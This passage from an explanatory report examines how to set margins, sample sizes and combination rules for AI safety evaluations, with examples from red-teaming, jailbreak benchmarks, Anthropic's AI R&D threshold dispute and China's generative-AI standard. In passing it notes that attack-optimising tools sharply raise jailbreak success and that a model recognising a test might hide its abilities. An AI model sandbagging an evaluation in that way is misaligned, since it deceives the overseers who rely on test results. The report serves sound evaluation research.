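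Later releases have kept these cut points. MLCommons (2025) added French in version 1.1, and the benchmark's MLCommons page still lists the same grading scale. The page also lists a draft jailbreak benchmark, which measures how much a system's safety drops under attack. The jailbreak benchmark matters because the original prompts don't adapt to the system. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study in which a tool that optimised prompts against a model raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A margin based on the noise in a fixed set of prompts would not cover a change that large.

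### Where margins stop helping

A margin requires a better score than the standard itself, which becomes impossible when the standard is very strict. If the limit is one harmful response in 10,000 and the test has 1,000 questions, even the best possible result, no harmful responses, is weak evidence that the model meets the limit. Since no better score is possible, the developer can only ask for more questions.

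Kaur calculates how many. The analysis concerns red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and compares two hypotheses. Under one, the model has an unacceptable harm rate p. Under the other, it has an acceptable rate of half that, because safety reports often claim a 50% improvement. If n independent trials produce no harm, the odds that the model is unacceptable change by a factor of

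[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

If the odds start even and L = 100, this factor must fall to 1/100. The last column of the table shows how often a model with the unacceptable rate would answer all of AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, without a harmful response.

| Unacceptable harm rate | Clean trials needed | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 915 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 9,204 | 59% |
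| 0.01% | 92,097 | 95% |
| 0.001% | 921,028 | 99.5% |

Testing for a harm rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed had 2,100 questions, which is enough for the first row but far too few for the rest. Low rates still matter, because a model that gives a harmful response once in 10,000 requests will do so about 100 times in a million.

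The exact numbers depend on the assumptions. For a harm rate of 1%, changing one assumption at a time has these effects:

| Change | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| None | 915 |
| The acceptable model never causes harm | 459 |
| The acceptable model's rate is only 10% lower, at 0.9% | about 4,560 |
| Nine in ten models are acceptable before the test | 478 |
| One trial produces harm | 1,053 |
| Prompts come in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 | about 1,740 |

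Comparing against a halved rate roughly doubles the required sample size, because a model with half the harm rate still produces some harm and is harder to distinguish from one with the full rate. The comparison also leaves out the rates in between, so a model with a harm rate of 0.7% fits neither hypothesis. However, none of these changes would bring 92,097 down close to the size of current benchmarks.

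In the row with one harmful result, the single failure does not rule out a release under a 1% limit. A model at that limit would produce about ten failures in 1,053 trials, so one failure is still good evidence that the rate is lower. But for a catastrophic capability, one reproducible success may be enough to rule out a release, because it proves that the model has the capability.

Kaur's result is discouraging for fixed lists of prompts but less so for skilled attackers. A procedure's value depends on how much more often it succeeds against unsafe models than against acceptable ones. Suppose an expert's campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, and three independent failures are enough for L = 100. If the expert would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, each failure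 divides the odds by only 1.5, and twelve are needed. These success rates are illustrative. To measure the rate against unsafe models, a developer would need to run the same campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability, which Kaur notes that almost no laboratory reports doing. If a model recognises a test and hides its abilities, the real success rate would be lower than the measured one.

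A single campaign also counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because the expert chooses each prompt in response to the last. Clean trials, however many, put an upper bound on the harm rate in ordinary use only if the test prompts resemble what users and attackers will send. Kaur found that, on two measures of text similarity, prompts from AdvBench and another common benchmark were more than three times as similar to one another as to real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the result doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

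### How frontier developers decide

The companies that build the most capable models don't normally state a cost ratio. Their safety frameworks use qualitative wording instead. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, let the company keep its existing safeguards for a model that was "sufficiently below" the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The word "sufficiently" implies a margin, but outsiders can't tell how wide it is.

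Some system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, do give numbers. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested how much the model improved people's plans for acquiring biological weapons. It had calculated that the risk would stay acceptable if participants with the model scored up to 2.8 times as high as those without it. The measured ratio was 2.53, which was under the limit but in effect inside a guard band. Anthropic concluded from this and other evidence that it couldn't rule out the higher level of risk, so it released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

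Precautionary classification also changes the cost ratio, L. If failing a test means that the developer can't release a model at all, the developer loses a lot from a false fail. If it only means adding filters and tighter security, the developer loses much less, so L is higher and the developer should accept a wider margin. Once they are in place, safeguards that reduce the harm from releasing a dangerous model lower L.

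A dispute in 2026 shows how much can depend on a threshold when a measurement falls close to it. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less certain. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

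In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR also made its own estimate that the company's scores on a combined capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). If the uncertainty is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, there is close to a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2.

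Under the cost-ratio rule, a 40% chance of having crossed the threshold is acceptable only if L is 1.5 or less. Anyone who thinks that wrongly treating the threshold as uncrossed is at least twice as bad as taking a needless precaution should therefore treat it as crossed, even though the best estimate is below 2.

That calculation understates the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The index also measures total progress, while the August statement was about AI's contribution. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. A narrower confidence interval would fix neither problem, because the first concerns the choice of method and the second the meaning of the threshold.

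On November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The policy covers observed or expected acceleration, and the company said its decision was "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. METR considered it plausible that observed progress had been enough in July. Both positions lead to the same classification in November but differ on whether the August verdict was a mistake.

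Outsiders can't easily judge who was right. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. They also said that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

### What evaluators should report about uncertainty

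A reader who wants to apply a margin needs at least a score, its standard error and the pass mark. In January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, released draft guidance that covers the standard error, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the draft as voluntary guidance for developers, companies that deploy models and outside evaluators. Evaluators should report confidence intervals or standard errors and should not generalise a result beyond what the benchmark covers, according to the summary of the draft in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026).

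The draft names two sources of variation that add together: randomness in the model's answers and the choice of test questions. It also warns that a statistical analysis may leave out others, such as prompt format. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports this approach but also asks evaluators to report worst-case outcomes and how severe the failures are, because an average can hide a system that fails rarely but catastrophically. Severity affects L because the cost of a false pass depends on what the failures do as well as how many there are.

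Readers often decide whether a model passes by checking that its whole confidence interval lies on the safe side of the pass mark. With a 95% interval, this amounts to a margin of 1.96 standard errors and an L of about 39. The same convention is used for dangerous capabilities, where that L may be too low, and for minor faults, where it may be too high.

There is less guidance on the decision itself. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes the interpretation of results. In November 2026, NIST opened another draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do.

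Under Kaur's proposed reporting template, evaluators would state, for each type of harm, the number of independent trials, the number of harmful results, the correlation between similar prompts, and the cost ratio and starting odds behind the decision. Most of this would take no new testing, but it would be a large change from current practice. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials, and none reported with the information about correlated results needed to interpret it.

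## Decisions that combine several evaluations or allow retests

Release decisions often depend on more than one test. China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. It sets safety requirements for generative AI services, mainly those that can influence public opinion. It requires at least 90% of a model's responses to be free of 31 listed risks, which range from inciting subversion of the state to discrimination and invasion of privacy.

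An appendix describes how to check this. Testers build a bank of at least 2,000 questions, draw at least 1,000 at random, and have people judge the model's responses. They then draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank again and judge the responses by technical means such as keywords and classifiers. The model must reach 90% in both checks. It must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and at most 5% of a set that it should answer, with at least 300 questions in each set. If the model misses any of these four thresholds, its output is non-compliant.

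The table shows how two models would do with the smallest permitted samples. One is truly a percentage point better than every mark, and the other is a point worse.

| Test | Questions | Pass mark | Better model passes | Worse model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual check | 1,000 | at least 90% safe | 88% | 17% |
| Technical check | 1,000 | at least 90% safe | 88% | 17% |
| Questions to refuse | 300 | at least 95% refused | 85% | 28% |
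| Questions to answer | 300 | at most 5% refused | 85% | 28% |
| All four | | | 55% | 0.2% |

If the errors are independent, requiring all four passes stops the worse model almost every time but also stops the better one 45% of the time.

The standard leaves several questions about sampling error open. It applies its 90% mark to the sampled responses, without a margin or confidence limits. It doesn't limit how many times a failed test can be repeated or specify whether the manual and technical checks may use the same questions. The appendix is only "for reference", so testers may have some freedom in handling these points.

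### Passing every test, any test or the average

The three basic rules for combining tests require a model to pass every test, as in the Chinese standard, to pass at least one, or to reach the pass mark with its average score. This table applies the rules to two independent tests of 1,000 questions each, with a pass mark of 90%.

| Rule | False pass (true rate 89%) | False fail (true rate 91%) |
|---|---|---|
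| One test only | 17% | 12% |
| Pass every test | 3% | 23% |
| Pass any test | 31% | 2% |
| Pass on the average | 8% | 6% |

Requiring a model to pass every test reduces false passes but increases false fails, while requiring it to pass only one does the opposite. Averaging the scores reduces both kinds of error because it turns the two tests into one test of 2,000 questions. In *A General Method for Estimating the Classification Reliability of Complex Decisions*, Douglas ran simulations that varied the number of tests and how strongly they were related, and found that adding the scores worked well under almost all conditions.

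Licensing exams often add up scores from several sections, but there is little research on how reliable the resulting pass/fail decisions are. Setzer, Cheng and Liu (2023), in *Classification Accuracy and Consistency of Compensatory Composite Test Scores*, compared two ways of estimating the consistency and accuracy of these decisions. The methods gave very similar results in a simulation, and the paper also shows how to use them on a real licensing exam. An evaluator who averages scores from several tests can therefore calculate the same statistics as for a single test.

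Averaging is appropriate when the tests measure the same property on comparable scales. If they measure different risks, a high score for medical advice could offset a low score for refusing to help with cyberattacks, which most developers would not want.

In the twelve-model example, four models pass both methods, six pass at least one, and five have an average of at least 90. Of the two disputed models, model 9 passes under the averaging rule with 91, and model 7 fails with 89.5. A developer should choose the rule before seeing the scores, since otherwise they could easily pick whichever rule passes a favoured model.

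### Shared questions and shared judges

The calculations so far assume that the tests make independent errors, where error means the difference between a score and the model's rate on all the questions the bank could have contained. Tests that share questions can violate this assumption. Two random draws of 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 have 500 questions in common on average. If the model handles a repeated question the same way each time and both tests score it correctly, the errors in the two scores have a correlation of 0.5. If both tests use the same 1,000 questions, the correlation is 1 and the second test adds no information.

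| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% model passes both checks | 77% | 80% | 88% |
| 89% model passes both checks | 3% | 7% | 17% |
| 89% model passes at least one of two | 31% | 27% | 17% |
| 89% model passes at least one of three attempts | 42% | 34% | 17% |

When evaluations share errors, any rule that combines or repeats them behaves more like a single test. Requiring two passes then protects less against false passes than it seems to, and retests add less to an unsafe model's chance of passing. *When Are Two Tests Better Than One?* (2025), a study of repeated testing motivated by semiconductor manufacturing, warns that assuming independence overstates accuracy when results are positively correlated. It also finds that accuracy depends heavily on how the tester classifies an item that passes one test and fails the other.

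New questions don't remove errors that come from a shared judge. With the lenient judge from the sixth section, a model with a true rate of 88% scores 91% on average, so it passes two checks with separate questions 77% of the time. If an accurate judge scores one of the checks, the model passes both less than 3% of the time.

This is a good argument for the Chinese standard's combination of human and technical checks. The benefit will be smaller if the classifier learned from the human checkers' own labels, because it may repeat their mistakes. The two checks may also differ in strictness. For samples of training data, the standard sets a pass mark of 96% for manual checks and 98% for technical ones, but for generated content it uses 90% for both. Unless someone has compared the two checks on the same responses, it is hard to know whether 90% is equally strict in both.

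### Reliable exams with an unreliable verdict

Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, analysed a rule at Heidelberg University's medical faculty that gave students credit for a group of subjects only if they passed all three of its exams, two written and one practical. The scores on each exam had a reliability above 0.75. Of the 147 students who took all three, seven failed at least one.

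Möltner and colleagues used a method that Douglas developed with Robert Mislevy. They transformed the scores to fit a joint normal distribution, used the reliabilities to estimate how the true scores were distributed, and calculated how often students above and below the required standard would pass. Agreement between the overall verdict and the students' true status had a kappa of 0.49, and agreement with the verdict from an equivalent set of exams had a kappa of 0.47. Just over half of the students who failed would have passed the equivalent set.

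The combined verdicts were inconsistent mainly because few students failed. As explained in the second section, two tests agree less about rarer verdicts, and a reliability of 0.75 is too low to identify a few failing students consistently. The rule for combining the exams was not the main cause, since the verdicts on the separate exams were even less consistent, with kappas from 0.33 to 0.41.

Heidelberg also let students retake each exam twice. Here are the estimates for 1,000 students, assuming they learn nothing between attempts:

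| | Unqualified students who pass | Qualified students who fail |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each exam | 4 of 23 | 34 of 977 |
| Up to three attempts at each exam | 12 of 23 | 2 of 977 |

With retakes, nearly all the qualified students passed, but so did more than half of the unqualified ones. In practice, students usually study before a retake, so some of those who pass later will have become qualified. The assumption that ability stays the same between attempts is more realistic for an AI model, which does not improve unless someone changes it, than for medical students.

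Möltner and colleagues suggest testing in two stages. The first exam would have a pass mark high enough that almost no unqualified student could pass. Students who didn't pass would take a second exam, with questions chosen to separate those just above the required standard from those just below it. They thought this would be difficult for universities to organise, but it should be easier for AI developers, who can run another test without having to bring students back.

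### Retesting a model that failed

Factories also have to decide which items to retest. *Repetitive Testing Strategies When the Testing Process Is Imperfect* compares retesting rejected items, which avoids scrapping good ones, with retesting accepted items, which keeps more faulty ones from reaching customers. If only failures are retested, an item needs to pass just once, whereas if only passes are retested, it must pass every time. A developer who retests a model only after it fails is therefore using the more lenient rule, perhaps unintentionally.

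Margolis and colleagues list several ways licensing boards have tried to limit false passes from retakes, including using a candidate's average score, most recent score or best score within a set period. But if candidates stop as soon as they pass, using the most recent score gives the same pass or fail result as using the best one.

Averaging the tests works better, but stopping after a pass can still bias the result. Suppose a model with a true rate of 89% takes a second test of 1,000 questions only if it fails the first, and then passes if its average across both tests is at least 90%. It passes on either the first test or the average about 20% of the time. If the developer had committed to 2,000 questions, it would pass only 8% of the time. The extra 12 points come from cases in which the model passes the first test by luck and doesn't take the second.

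A board could also raise the pass mark for later attempts. Margolis and colleagues note that this may be open to legal challenge, since candidates would face different standards. The objection seems weaker for AI models if the marks rise on a published schedule that applies to every developer. But the regulator would need to know about every attempt, including private tests that the developer did not submit.

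If a developer retrains a model after it fails, the new version needs a new test, because the old result may no longer describe it. The test should also use new questions, in case the retraining used the old ones. The Chinese standard suggests that developers optimise their models with a bank of risky questions and then retest them, but it does not require that bank to be separate from the one used for the official assessment.

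### Critical items

An overall pass rate can hide a complete failure on one type of risk. The Chinese standard requires at least 50 questions on promoting terrorism or extremism, which would make up only 2.5% of a 2,000-question bank. A model that gave unsafe responses to all 50 and safe responses to 95% of the rest would score about 93% and pass. It might also pass the refusal test, which needs only 20 questions on each risk in a bank of 500. A model that answered all 20 on terrorism or extremism and refused the rest would score 96%.

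Some licensing exams prevent this with critical items, which fail a candidate outright whatever the total score. Buckendahl and Davis-Becker (2012), in *Evaluating the Appropriateness and Use of Domain Critical Errors*, discuss an American dental exam that automatically fails candidates who drill the wrong tooth or commit a major breach of infection control. They call it "perilous" to base a verdict on so few items, because a single right-or-wrong item has very low reliability. The exam therefore has three examiners score each candidate independently, and an error counts only if at least two of them report it. They also recommend reserving automatic failure for errors that a practitioner could not correct afterwards, such as drilling a healthy tooth, rather than errors like a badly shaped hole, which can often be fixed before the filling goes in.

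Data from this exam show why confirmation matters. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment*, found that a second examiner confirmed only 111 of 280 reported critical errors, or 40%. Individual examiners' verdicts matched the final verdict 96% of the time when the candidate passed, but only 56% of the time when a critical error failed the candidate. (The paper prints the second figure as 65%, but its counts, 177 out of 316, give 56%.)

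Critical items also changed many verdicts. On the three procedures that counted both minor and critical errors, 31 of 711 attempts failed, and 22 of those would have passed if only minor errors had counted. Whether the critical items were very useful or very unfair depends on whether those 22 candidates were dangerous or the examiners were mistaken.

Requiring confirmation reduces false alarms but means missing more real errors. Suppose each of three examiners independently reports a critical error for 2% of good candidates and notices 60% of real ones. If one report is enough, 6% of good candidates fail and 94% of real errors count. Requiring two reports lowers these figures to 0.1% and 65%. A developer can save an AI model's responses and show them to as many people as necessary, so a better option is to have one judge flag responses liberally and experts examine every flagged response.

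The objection about reliability applies more to safe responses on a critical item than to dangerous ones. As the previous section noted, one confirmed dangerous response may be enough to rule out a release, but one safe response is much weaker evidence. A model that responds dangerously in 1% of attempts will pass a single attempt 99% of the time, so developers who use critical items should repeat each one many times, with varied wording.

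### Requiring five safe attempts

*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 110 ordinary office requests, each with a hidden risk. In one, a manager asks the agent to schedule a meeting about putting an employee on a formal improvement plan, and the agent has to avoid revealing the reason on a calendar that the whole company can see. Each agent attempts every task five times, and a task counts as safe only if the agent avoids a harmful action in all five attempts. The agent may stop and ask the user instead of finishing.

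GPT-6 Astra was safe on all five attempts for 72.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 for 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash for 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro for 9.1%. If one safe attempt is enough, DeepSeek ranks above Gemini, with 51.8% of tasks compared with 46.4%. The order changes because DeepSeek's results varied between attempts on about 43% of tasks, compared with 23% for Gemini.

The argument for the strict rule is that one leaked secret can do lasting harm, however many earlier requests went well. But it is hard to tell from the rule's results how often an agent acts unsafely. GPT-6 Astra had at least one unsafe attempt out of five on 27.3% of tasks, so the share of all its attempts that were safe could be anywhere from 73%, if all five were unsafe on each of those tasks, to 95%, if only one was. The result also depends on the number of attempts. An agent with a 99% chance of being safe on each attempt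 would be safe on all five attempts for 95% of tasks, but on all 100 attempts for only 37%.

Requiring five safe attempts also compounds a judge's false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe attempts at random, a perfectly safe agent would score only 77%. In *BARC-Bench*, the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and its verdicts matched the majority of three human reviewers on 90% of 300 attempts. The reviewers saw the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree, and the paper does not report what share of the disagreements were false alarms. A company that wanted to set a pass mark for this benchmark would first need to measure the judge's false alarms. Li and Luu's team also deliberately chose hard tasks, keeping those on which GPT-5.6 Sol usually failed, so the percentages are a poor estimate of how often agents cause harm in ordinary office work.

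### When two evaluations split on a model

If two evaluations cover different risks, a model can consistently pass one and fail the other. When each risk is serious enough to prevent release, the developer should require the model to pass both, and make the tests long enough to keep false fails rare. A model one point better than every pass mark in the Chinese standard would have to pass each of the four tests about 97% of the time to pass them all 90% of the time. This would take roughly 3,100 questions for each content check and 1,450 for each refusal test, instead of 1,000 and 300.

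If the evaluations are supposed to measure the same risk, the developer should check whether chance could explain the gap between a model's two scores. In the twelve-model example, model 9 scored 93 under method A and 89 under method B. With 1,000 separate questions per method, the 4-point gap has a standard error of 1.3 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But B's scores are 2 points lower on average across all twelve models, and the remaining 2 points could easily be noise.

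More questions would not show whether A or B has the right level of strictness. The developer needs other evidence, such as expert labels for a sample of responses from each method. If the experts conclude that B is too strict, the developer can lower B's pass mark to 88, as in the third section, and model 9 would then pass. Model 7 would be exactly on the new mark, so it would need more data.

When two judges have scored the same responses, the developer should look at the individual disagreements. Suppose the judges disagree about 30 of 1,000 responses, and only the stricter judge calls 25 of those unsafe. Random errors would rarely produce such an uneven split, and experts can read all 30.

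When noise is a plausible explanation, more data can help, and labeling new questions usually helps more than relabeling old ones. Dorner (2024) proves a version of this for comparing the accuracy of two classifiers. With a fixed number of imperfect labels, labeling more items once each is better than labeling fewer items several times and taking a majority vote. Comparing a score with a pass mark is more complicated, because label errors can shift the score even when they don't change which classifier is better. If 5% of labels are wrong in each direction, a model with a true rate of 91% will average 87%. The developer also needs some carefully checked labels to correct the score.

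*Accuracy and cost comparison in medical testing using sequential testing strategies*, by Ahmed, Mcclish and Schubert, includes a rule that uses a second medical test only when the first is inconclusive. An AI evaluator could treat scores within two points on either side of the pass mark as inconclusive and give those models a second test of fixed size. Unlike retesting only after a failure, this also retests models that narrowly passed, perhaps by luck.

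Developers sometimes have to decide whether to release a model before they know why two evaluations disagree. Böttcher and Felder show in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* that the best combination of medical tests depends on how likely the disease was before testing and on the benefits and harms of treatment. The same reasoning applies to a release. If a false pass would do far more harm than a false fail, the developer should require the model to pass both evaluations until someone has explained the disagreement. If the only consequence of failing is an extra safeguard that is easy to add, the developer can add it immediately and investigate afterwards.
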